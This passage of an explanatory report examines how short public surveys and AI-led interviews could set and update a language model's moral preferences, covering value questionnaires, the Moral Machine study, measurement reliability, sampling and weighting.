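# Using short public surveys and AI interviews to set and update a language model's moral preferences

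## What it means to set a model's values by survey

Setting a language model's values by survey means asking a sample of people what matters to them, combining their answers into a target, and adjusting the model towards it. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers already shape how these programs answer moral questions. Under this proposal, they would rely partly on a public survey to decide how, and would repeat the survey as opinion changes.

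A developer could ask a thousand people ten questions, including one about how much care grown children owe an ageing parent. An AI system would read each person's answers and ask about anything left open, such as whether the duty still holds if the parent was cruel. The developer would then turn the replies into scores and combine them. If the combined scores gave family duty more weight than the model's own answers did, the developer would adjust the model until its advice to a user with an ailing father reflected that weight. A year later, the developer would run the survey again to see whether opinion had changed.

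That pass involves seven tasks: writing the questionnaire, finding people to answer it, choosing each next question, conducting the interview, combining answers that disagree, changing the model, and keeping the result current. Most published studies cover only one or two.

### Where a model's moral preferences come from now

A model's moral preferences are regular tendencies in its judgements and advice. If many users ask, in different words, whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, the replies may lean one way more often than the other. The term implies nothing about whether the model has feelings or convictions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives a similar definition: a stable structure of preferences that shows across many contexts. It also cautions that models change their answers when someone repeats a question, so a spread of answers describes a model better than any one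 reply.

These tendencies have several origins. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, and it picks up attitudes that are common there. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) warn in *LKValues* that models trained mostly on English text can misjudge what people in other societies think proper. Paid workers then compare pairs of replies, a second program learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developer trains the model towards replies with high predicted scores. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that a few contractors make these comparisons, on instructions from even fewer of the developer's employees.

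Many developers also write a behaviour document, which sets out principles they train the model to follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of such a document is that people can read it, cite it and argue with it, whereas thousands of rater comparisons leave the values unstated. The writers of these documents are still mostly insiders. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send feedback.

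One reason to ask the public is that someone still has to choose a model's values, however capable the model becomes. OpenAI takes the view that intelligence alone cannot settle ethical trade-offs on which people disagree. Another reason is that the present group of raters is narrow. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing them with panels selected to resemble the wider public. Beltoft and colleagues add that a country that builds its own model without deciding on its values may end up with the norms of the large AI companies.

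*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a serious objection to this approach. A developer who scores a machine by its closeness to survey results is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and a majority can be wrong. A survey cannot answer this objection because it measures what people think, not whether they are right. The better case for surveying people rests on who is entitled to decide a model's values. That case also allows for limits that survey results cannot change. The Model Spec already separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can, and public opinion seems a more natural guide to the defaults than to the hard rules.

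### From answers to an adjusted model

To compare a public with a model, researchers must first describe both in the same form. A value profile is a set of scores for how much weight a person, a population or a model gives to each of several values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a profile might give family duty 0.8, personal freedom 0.6 and obedience to authority 0.3. Researchers often take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who named ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Do LLMs Have Values?* represents the human answers and the model's answers as points in a space with one dimension for each of the ten values.

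The population baseline is the value profile that a developer estimates for a population from a sample and uses as the model's starting target. It includes all the errors from the sample and the questions.

A developer can move a model towards the baseline in two main ways, fine-tuning and activation steering. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, which permanently changes the numbers inside the model that determine its replies. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes one such set, made up of 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on one of Schwartz's ten values. Activation steering shifts the model's answers without changing those numbers. While the model processes a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the developer adds a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to them. The original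 behaviour returns when the developer stops adding the vector.

### Values, cases, wanted behaviour, and opinions about AI

The word "values" covers several kinds of survey question, and an answer to one kind is poor evidence about another.

Questions about **general values** cover what matters to a person in life as a whole, such as family, tradition or freedom. The best-known source of these questions is the World Values Survey. According to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), it has measured social, political, moral and cultural values in many countries over several rounds.

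In **concrete moral cases**, the respondent decides what should be done in a particular situation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, the first patient stood to gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second stood to gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited longer and would be able to work more hours afterwards. About 63 per cent of the answers favoured the first patient. Almost all participants would presumably have agreed that both lives matter, but a hospital could not have used that agreement to choose between the patients.

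**Questions about wanted behaviour** ask how a model should act towards a user. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a Christian girl who tells a chatbot that she is considering an abortion. Some interviewees wanted the model to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, while others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience. Neither answer shows whether the interviewee opposes abortion. Someone firmly opposed to it could still want a chatbot to stay out of the decision, so a developer who trained the model on that person's general values would get the wanted behaviour wrong.

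Opinions about AI are a fourth category, often mistaken for one of the others. Knowing whether someone trusts chatbots, fears for their job or wants stricter regulation is little help in deciding what a model should tell a user with an ailing father, though it is relevant to other decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) sets out the points in development at which the public could have a say. The earliest, long before fine-tuning, is the decision whether to build and deploy a system for a given use at all.

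Open-ended consultations easily mix these kinds. Klingefjord and colleagues list statements that an earlier public exercise produced as shared values, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". They reasonably ask whether voting for such a statement shows that the voter holds any particular value.

### The Moral Machine and the voting system built on it

The idea of learning a machine's ethics from a mass survey predates today's chatbots. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that researchers opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

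Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in a session. A car's brakes had failed, and it could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicked on the preferred outcome. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or elderly
- legal crossing or jaywalking
- fit or less fit
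- higher or lower social status

The site asked what the self-driving car should do, so it combined two of the kinds above, a concrete case and how a machine should behave. People might judge a human driver differently.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one, which conflicted with a German ethics commission's 2017 ruling that self-driving cars must make no distinction by age. Awad and colleagues concluded only that a government that went against the public's preferences would have to explain why, not that governments should follow them. They also found three large clusters of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian and Islamic countries, a difference that a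 single worldwide baseline would have hidden.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the site's data to build a program that could choose for a car. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, and built the program in four steps.

1. *Collect.* Each person compares pairs of outcomes. The program stores an outcome as a list *x* of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether they were crossing legally.
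2. *Learn.* The program estimates a list of weights *β* for each person, one weight per number. Multiplying weights by numbers and adding up gives the outcome a score, *β·x*. The chance that the person prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent; a lead of one point gives about 84 per cent.
3. *Summarise.* The program averages the weights of all 1.3 million people into one list.
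4. *Decide.* In a new dilemma it scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the averaged weights represent society in their model, a wide range of common voting rules would accept the same winner. The averaged list is much like a population baseline for a language model, in which one set of weights represents everybody.

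On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options, and in 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures check only the third step, because they compare two calculations from the same estimated weights. Nobody could ask the 1.3 million people to vote on the test dilemmas, and the estimates may be weak. The real visitors had supplied about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with 20 invented voters, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Any ten-question survey will need a partial remedy like the one in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which treats each person as a variation on a group, so that other people's answers help to fill the gaps in a short set.

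Visitors to the site were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this and warned policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what a society prefers. They expected preferences to shift once self-driving cars had killed real people, and called their results the baseline for measuring the change.

### How much of the loop exists

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no published project that runs the whole loop repeatedly, only projects that run different combinations of its parts. The searches did not cover company websites or the news, so a project that runs the whole loop repeatedly may exist outside the research literature.

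| Work | People asked | Follow-up questions | Way of combining answers | Change to a model | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 2.3 million website visitors | None | Average effect of each factor | None | No |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | 1.3 million visitors to the same site | None | Average of individual weights | New prototype for cars | No |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Chatbot interview | Participants judge which value is wiser | None | No |
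| Muthugala and colleagues | 205 volunteers in Sri Lanka | None | Keep values that over half endorse | Three language models fine-tuned | No |
| Beltoft and colleagues | Simulated citizens | None | Deliberation in a committee | None | In simulation only |

The Sri Lankan project comes closest to completing the whole process once, from survey to trained model. Muthugala and colleagues ran an online survey for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English, tested 51 candidate values, and kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed. They then turned Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 training examples, each linking a situation to one of the 40 values, and fine-tuned three models. Accuracy on their test of value judgements rose from 61 to 86 per cent for one version of a small Qwen model and fell from 73 to 57 per cent for Aya-Expanse. Survey respondents determined which values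 went into the training, but how often each value appeared depended on news coverage, so a value with 51 per cent support could outweigh one with 95 per cent. Sri Lankan students had checked the test's correct answers, so the scores do not show whether any model moved closer to the views of the 205 survey respondents.

The public has already influenced working models. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving Anthropic, people proposed and voted on principles for a model, which researchers then trained. OpenAI lists an effort it calls collective alignment among its ways of gathering feedback on the Model Spec.

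Repeating surveys to update a model's values is the least tested part of the approach. Boerstler and colleagues point out that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always question each person only once. Beltoft and colleagues propose regular public revision of a model's constitution, but have tried it only on simulated citizens. In that simulation, the constitution stayed stable with half of the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned citizens held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The World Values Survey does cover the same topics in successive waves. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used these waves to examine GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that their answers reflected opinion in the latest wave better than in earlier ones. However, the study only measured finished models and did not adjust them afterwards.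 Public opinion can change quickly enough to matter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a literature review, lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the difficulties that arose when OpenAI funded experiments in collective decisions about model behaviour.

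## What a short questionnaire can measure

A value profile can cover only the values that the questionnaire asked about, and ten questions can't cover many. Psychologists have spent decades writing and testing questionnaire items (single questions or statements), and a developer could reuse them. The best-known questionnaires differ a good deal in what counts as a value and in how concrete their items are.

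### The main questionnaires

Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as power and achievement, serve similar goals, so one action can promote both. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who seeks novelty and risk usually gives up some security. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) groups the ten into four broader values. Openness to change is opposite conservation (keeping to custom, rules and safety), and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature).

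His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values with short descriptions of imaginary people. A portrait for self-direction begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." One for power describes a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) preferred portraits to his earlier list of abstract terms because people with little schooling found the terms hard to rate. He simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

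The score for each value is the average of its items. The 21-item version, written for the European Social Survey, has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. GESIS, a German social-science institute, lists a coding in which 1 means "very much like me", so researchers who use it must reverse the numbers to make a high score mean a high priority.

The obvious candidate for a ten-question survey is a 10-item version of the 40-item PVQ, with one item for each value. Sandy, Gosling and colleagues (2017) describe it in *The Development and Validation of Brief and Ultrabrief Measures of Values*. They cut the PVQ to 20 items and then to 10, choosing the items using answers from 38,049 people and checking them on another 29,143. The short forms reproduced the full questionnaire's pattern of correlations. A developer could also measure fewer values with more items for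 each. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* (2024) offers 17 items that measure only the four broader values.

Researchers rarely use the raw averages. One correction, called centring, subtracts a person's average rating across all items from their score for each value. Suppose Ana gives benevolence 6 and power 4, and her overall average is 5. Ben gives benevolence 4 and power 2, and his overall average is 3. On the raw scores, Ana seems to care about power as much as Ben cares about the people close to him. After centring, both score +1 for benevolence and −1 for power. Schwartz gives two reasons for correcting scores in this way or a similar one: people differ in how freely they use the top of a scale, whatever they are rating, and their conduct depends on how they trade one value against another. However, centred scores would not change if a whole population came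 to care more about every value by the same amount, and a rise in one centred score always forces a fall elsewhere. A developer comparing a model with the public would have to centre the model's scores as well.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire rests on a different theory, in which moral judgement grows out of a few intuitive concerns, or foundations. The original version, the MFQ-30, has six items for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In half the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgement of right and wrong, for example "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Answers are on a six-point scale, and the six answers for each foundation add up to a score from 6 to 36. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral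 Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a Norwegian sample of 1,282 people for comparison, whose scores averaged about 27 for care and fairness and between 20 and 22 for loyalty, authority and purity.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues later revised the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the people psychologists most often study.) The revised version, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality (treating everyone alike) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). It has 36 items and a five-point scale (Münker, 2025, *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*).

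The World Values Survey includes moral items in which respondents rate acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce, abortion and euthanasia from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). These items fall between a general value and a concrete case, because each names an act but leaves out the circumstances. A respondent who gives abortion a 5 may think it half wrong in every case, or entirely right in some cases and entirely wrong in others.

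None of these questionnaires gives a separate score for how much weight the public puts on caring for an ageing parent. Schwartz's scheme divides this among several values. Honouring parents and elders counts as conformity, the welfare of people close to oneself as benevolence, and the safety of the family as security. Two populations with the same ten scores could therefore disagree about family duty, and a developer could not tell from the scores.

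### What brevity costs

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest is random error, such as a misread word or a toss-up between two boxes. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows as researchers add items:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of items for one value, and *r* is the average correlation between any two. With *r* = 0.3, two items give 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. Four items give 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, and ten give 3/3.7, or 0.81. The formula assumes that the items measure the value equally well and that their errors are uncorrelated.

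Here *k* is the number of items for a single value. Ten questions about benevolence would measure it well, but spreading them over ten values leaves one question for each, and the reliability of each score falls to *r*, or 0.3.

Random error makes a population's average less precise, but surveying more people can make up for this because answers that are too high and too low tend to cancel out. The variance in observed scores equals the true variance divided by the reliability, so at a reliability of 0.46, a developer needs 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many people to estimate the average as precisely as with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. Surveying more people doesn't make any one person's profile more accurate.

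| Items per value (*r* = 0.3) | Reliability | Respondents needed, against a perfect measure | Apparent spread of views, against the true spread | Chance of putting two random people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 68% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 74% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 79% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 86% |

The last column assumes that true scores and errors both follow a bell curve. Guessing would get the order right half the time, so one or two items per value are a weak basis for tailoring a model to an individual user.

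The exaggerated spread also affects estimates for a whole population. Suppose about 5 per cent of people are truly more than two standard deviations from the average on some value. On the same bell-curve assumption, a two-item score would place about 17 per cent of people that far from the average. A developer who accepted these scores uncritically would mistake what is mostly noise for public disagreement. Multiplying the observed variance by the reliability gives an estimate of the true spread, but it doesn't show which of the people with extreme scores actually hold extreme views.

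Published figures for the PVQ are close to these. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.57 for the 21-item PVQ, 0.64 for the 40-item version and 0.77 for the revised 57-item version. Alpha estimates reliability from how strongly the items for a value correlate. The 40-item figure is almost exactly what the formula gives for four items at *r* = 0.3. Most people finish the 21 items in two to five minutes. The two longer versions both take four to eight minutes, because the revised version uses one sentence per portrait and the older ones use two. Shortening each item may therefore save time better than dropping items.

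Low alphas make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Schwartz chose items to cover different parts of a value. Power, for example, has one item about wealth and another about authority, and people can want one without the other. Asking about wealth twice would raise the alpha but measure power less fully. When students took the PVQ again two or six weeks later, the correlations between their first and second scores ran from 0.62 to 0.88, higher than most of the alphas. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *VISTA* that people answer less carefully as a survey goes on, so lengthening a questionnaire adds back some of the error that the extra items remove.

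### Errors that more respondents do not remove

Reliability calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula does not distinguish a shared value from a shared mistake. If something pushes most people's answers in the same direction, the items will still correlate and the reliability will look acceptable, but even a sample of a million people will give a very precise but wrong estimate.

One such push is a habit of agreeing with almost any statement. Questionnaire writers often counter it by pairing items that point in opposite directions. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, give the example of "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless". Agreeing with both gives a score in the middle. The PVQ portraits all point the same way, so researchers rely on centring instead. Habitually ticking "like me" raises all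 ten scores together, and subtracting the person's average from each score removes that increase.

Scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are sums of a person's ratings, so a habit of rating everything high or low affects them. In the Norwegian sample, people who scored high on care also tended to score high on each of the other four foundations. This could be because some people give higher ratings in general, or because some people see more things as moral matters than others do. The questionnaire does include two items that detect inattentive respondents. The Norwegian researchers used them to drop 35 people, and a stricter rule that Andersen and Dichas applied would have excluded about 8 per cent of those who remained. Two such items would take up a fifth of a ten-question survey.

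People also answer to look good. Israeli students rated power second from bottom among the ten values, both on the PVQ and on Schwartz's older list of abstract terms. They may care little for wealth and status, or they may dislike admitting that they care. The values came out in nearly the same order on both questionnaires, with a correlation of 0.95 between the averages. Schwartz reasonably took this as evidence that the result does not depend on the method, but people describe themselves in both, so a wish to seem unselfish would affect both. Portraits may reduce the problem, since respondents only compare themselves with someone else, but respondents can still tell which answer is the modest one.

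Wording can change results even when the words seem interchangeable. A widely used four-item set by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz recounts a study that replaced one of the materialist goals, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs", which substantially changed the number of people who counted as materialists. More people did so with the jobs version when unemployment was high, and with the prices version when inflation was high. A developer who repeated either version each year would mistake changes in the economy for changes in values. People can also choose the same goal for different reasons. Someone who picks freedom of speech may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

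The order of questions can have a similar effect. A respondent who has just answered several questions about burglary may rate security higher than one who has just answered questions about holidays. Shuffling the items for each respondent spreads this effect across all the items. Shuffling doesn't fix a badly worded item, because every respondent still reads the same words.

### When the same question means different things

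Comparing countries adds a further problem. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when people in different groups who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average. Researchers check this by treating each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading shows how strongly answers to an item change with the value, and the intercept is the answer people would give at a fixed starting level of that value. For the item "Obeying all the laws is important to her", if the word for "important" sounds milder in one language, its speakers may answer half a point higher than others who care about rules just as much. Their intercept is then higher, and their country will look more law-abiding than it is.

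Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same items belong to the same values in every group. At the metric level, the loadings also match, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as age. They can compare averages, which make up a population baseline, only at the scalar level, where the intercepts match too.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier tests of the 21-item PVQ across European countries could separate only seven values, because some neighbouring ones merged. The loadings of those seven matched across countries, but the intercepts did not. The 57-item version divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones, and in a test across eight countries, the intercepts matched exactly for 10 of the 19. When Cieciuch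 and colleagues re-ran the analysis with a method that allows small differences between countries, all 19 passed.

The more lenient method is easier to pass, but simulations suggest that the differences it permits do little harm. The samples were small groups of volunteers, from 201 people in Switzerland to 547 in Poland, and Cieciuch and colleagues want the result confirmed on whole populations. Until then, a developer could take large gaps between countries seriously and ignore small ones. The version that passed has 57 items, so its result does not carry over to a ten-item form. Nobody can run the test on a form with one item per value, because the test compares the items for each value with one another.

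Evidence on whether the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures five foundations is mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested a short form in 30 societies and found support for the five foundations in all of them taken together, although some items reflected their foundation more strongly in some cultures than in others. This result supports the structure of the answers, but the variation between cultures means that a two-point difference in average loyalty between two countries has no clear meaning. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviews the evidence and reports that other studies have failed to recover the five foundations, especially outside the West.

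### General values and concrete cases

A developer could avoid some of these problems by asking about cases instead. In a paired choice, respondents have to pick one of two outcomes, so they can't agree with both, and their answer directly shows which consideration they put first. Ratings let a person call every value very important, which doesn't help settle a conflict between values. Ranking the values would also force a choice, but only in the abstract.

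Cases are also hard to interpret because they contain so much detail. The two patients in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney question differed in four ways, and a single answer does not show which difference decided it. Finding out requires asking about many pairs with different details, and the result then applies only to kidneys. A ten-question survey could cover one such topic thinly or ask about one case on each of ten topics.

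Whether to use general items or cases depends largely on how well people's answers to general items predict their views on cases. Van den Berg and colleagues examined a related link, between general moral values and everyday behaviour, in three Dutch studies.

- *Volunteering and care.* Six items on care and fairness from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not predict whether 2,320 people did voluntary work, or how many hours they spent looking after someone.
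- *Lockdown rules.* Among 1,396 people in May 2020, four general values (group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness) explained at most 2.7 per cent of the variation in how far they kept to the Covid rules, beyond what age, sex and education explained.
- *Meat.* Among 2,379 people, the same care and fairness items barely predicted how often they ate meat substitutes, with a standardised effect of 0.07. Six items about animals, such as whether society has a moral duty to promote their welfare, had an effect of 0.23. Once the analysis included those, the general items added nothing detectable.

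Unreliable measurement cannot explain the weak results for volunteering and meat, because the general scale in those studies had a high alpha of 0.88. Van den Berg and colleagues instead point to the steps between holding a value and acting on it. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge what it requires, intend to act on that judgement and then do so. The judgement alone can differ between people with the same values, and between situations. One person who cares about others speeds to hospital with a sick mother, while another keeps to the limit to avoid endangering others. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty will refuse a friend an irregular permit, but will still save that friend from drowning before a stranger. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* adds that general questionnaires record the story people tell about themselves, which they reinterpret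 as circumstances change.

These findings do not transfer directly to language models, because the Dutch studies measured what people reported doing, while a developer wants to know what people think a user should do or what a model should tell the user. Laziness, temptation and lack of time can keep people from doing what they think is right, but they don't interfere when someone gives an opinion on a case. General values may well predict judgements better than behaviour, but these studies did not test that. Their most useful result for a questionnaire writer is the gap between 0.07 and 0.23, which suggests that a few items on the topic at hand work better than a few general ones.

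The argument for general items is that a developer cannot predict every topic users will raise. Survey answers about kidneys and animal welfare, for example, give little guidance on whether to lend money to a brother. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, and argues that inferring them from opinions on specific issues would take many questions from many areas of life. If he is right, a few general items would guide a model on more topics than the same number of questions about specific cases.

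A person's answers to general questions carry some information about specific opinions the survey did not ask about, but too little to decide any particular case. Xu and colleagues trained a program to predict how 858 Americans had answered questions about medicine, science and risk. Giving it each person's answers to 18 abstract statements about what the world is like improved its predictions by 2.0 percentage points. On the World Values Survey, where the program could use about 130 of a person's answers on politics, religion, ethics and other topics, its predictions were 8.7 points better with that person's answers than with someone else's. However, the 18 statements covered beliefs about the world rather than moral values, and some of the improvement on the World Values Survey may have come from people's habits in using the answer scales.

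### What ten questions can fix in a model's profile

Suppose a developer gives the ten-item form of the PVQ to a random sample of 1,000 people. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.3 points on the six-point scale, the average for each value will be accurate to within about 0.08 points, leaving aside the systematic errors. That is accurate enough to rank values whose averages differ by a few tenths of a point. The survey would therefore reveal a mismatch if the model's answers ranked obedience above kindness and the public ranked them the other way round.

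Such a reversal may be rare between two publics. Schwartz cites research in more than 60 countries that found broad agreement on the order of the ten values. A ten-item survey might therefore produce much the same ranking wherever the developer ran it, and a model that already gave a typical human ranking would need little adjustment. The differences between populations are smaller, and a shared reluctance to admit to ambition or a translation that softens an item's wording could produce differences of about the same size.

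Comparing a model's scores with people's has the same weakness as comparing scores between countries. The developer has to assume that a score of 4.5 means the same for the model as for a person, but Andersen and Dichas cite a warning that questionnaires written for people may measure something different in a language model.

A developer who needs only population averages can cover more values with a ten-question survey by giving different people different questions. If each of 1,000 respondents answered a random 10 of the 57 items in the revised PVQ, every item would collect about 175 answers, and the averages would cover all 19 of the narrower values. The developer could mix in concrete cases in the same way. Each person's profile would be incomplete, but one item per value would not describe an individual well anyway.

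Ten general items cannot show how much weight people would give each value in a particular case. High scores on both benevolence and self-direction do not show whether people think a daughter should give up a job abroad to look after her father, because the two values favour different choices. They certainly do not show whether people think a chatbot should offer her an opinion. Finding out both requires questions about such cases and about the model's behaviour, and the ten general items can at most help to choose which of those questions to ask.

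## Who is asked, and whom the answers represent

Before looking for respondents, a developer has to decide whose values the population baseline should describe. The developer could survey the model's users, the adults of a country, or everyone the model affects, and the same questions may produce a different baseline for each group. The daughter who asks a chatbot whether to give up her job abroad is one of its users, but her father may never have opened it, even though the reply could affect him more than her.

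### Choosing the population

Users are the easiest group to reach, because the developer already has their accounts, and they are the people who receive the advice, but they are not typical of the public. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 6 per cent of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private life in late 2025, and that this group leaned young, male, urban and university-educated. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not use AI at all. These are opinions about AI, but groups that differ this much in age and education may well differ in their moral values too. Anthropic had earlier interviewed 81,000 users of its model Claude, and the new survey let it reach people who do not use AI.

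A country's adults are a more natural choice for a model that people encounter in schools, clinics and offices whether or not they signed up for it. Census offices also publish counts of adults by age, sex and education, which a developer needs to weight the answers. However, a developer whose model has users in a hundred countries would need a sample in each, and a survey of adults leaves out the teenagers who use chatbots.

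Surveying everyone the model affects best fits the argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But no list of those people exists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them or check whether a sample resembles them. The closest practical option is probably to survey a sample of all adults, with extra interviews of people whom the model's advice often concerns, such as older people who depend on relatives.

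### Random selection and self-selection

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A researcher might draw home addresses at random from a postal list and invite one adult at each. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards, and nobody knows any given person's chance of being in it.

Random selection makes the error from chance predictable. When *n* people answer and a share *p* of them agrees, the margin of error is

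margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In about 95 of every 100 random samples, the survey's figure falls within the margin of error of the true one. For a sample of 1,000 people and a share near 50 per cent, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people.

Probability samples have a weakness too, because most people decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a June 2026 wave of the American Trends Panel, whose members the centre recruits at random. Of the 4,069 members it invited, 3,488 answered (86 per cent), and the margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3 per cent when it accounts for everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. The centre therefore has to assume that, after weighting, the people who answered resemble everyone else. Random recruitment still keeps out people who go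 looking for surveys to fill in.

A larger sample reduces only the error from chance. Suppose exactly half of a country's 250 million adults agree with a statement, and 2.5 million of them give their opinion on a website. If 1.05 per cent of those who agree take part, but only 0.95 per cent of those who disagree do, the site will show 52.5 per cent agreement, which is 2.5 points too high. The formula would give a margin of 0.06 points, about a fortieth of the actual error. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by about 2.5 points too. The Moral Machine's large sample of 2.3 million visitors does not reduce this kind of error.

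### Weighting the answers

Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Suppose 1,000 people say whether a chatbot should stay neutral when a user asks about a family duty. If graduates make up 70 per cent of the sample but only 40 per cent of the population, weighting counts each graduate's answer less and each non-graduate's answer more.

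| Group | People in the sample | Share of the population | Weight | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 700 | 40% | 0.57 | 70% |
| Non-graduates | 300 | 60% | 2.00 | 40% |

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Without weights, agreement is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40, or 61 per cent. With them, it is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40, or 52 per cent, which is close to an even split.

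The correction costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on 300 people. Survey researchers describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,429, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,429, or about 700. The margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

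The third column of the table depends on which population the developer wants to describe. If the developer chose the model's users instead, and 65 per cent of them were graduates, the same 1,000 answers would give about 60 per cent agreement. The developer cannot say which figure is right without first choosing a population.

Real surveys weight on several traits at once, usually by matching one trait, then the next, and repeating until all of them fit. This corrects the balance between groups but not bias within a group. Suppose 40 per cent of the non-graduates who answer surveys agree, but only 30 per cent of all non-graduates do. The true national figure is then 46 per cent, but the weighted estimate will still be 52 per cent. Weighting on age and education helps only to the extent that those traits are related to both the answers and the decision to take part. For moral questions, religious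 belief and trust in institutions probably matter too, and population counts for them are harder to find. Weighting also cannot add people who had no chance of answering, such as those without internet access in an online survey.

### Estimates for small groups

Developers may also want to know what particular groups think, but even a large survey has too few respondents in narrowly defined groups. Dividing 1,000 Americans by state, six age bands, two sexes and four levels of education creates more than 2,400 combinations, most of them empty. Multilevel regression with poststratification addresses this problem in two steps.

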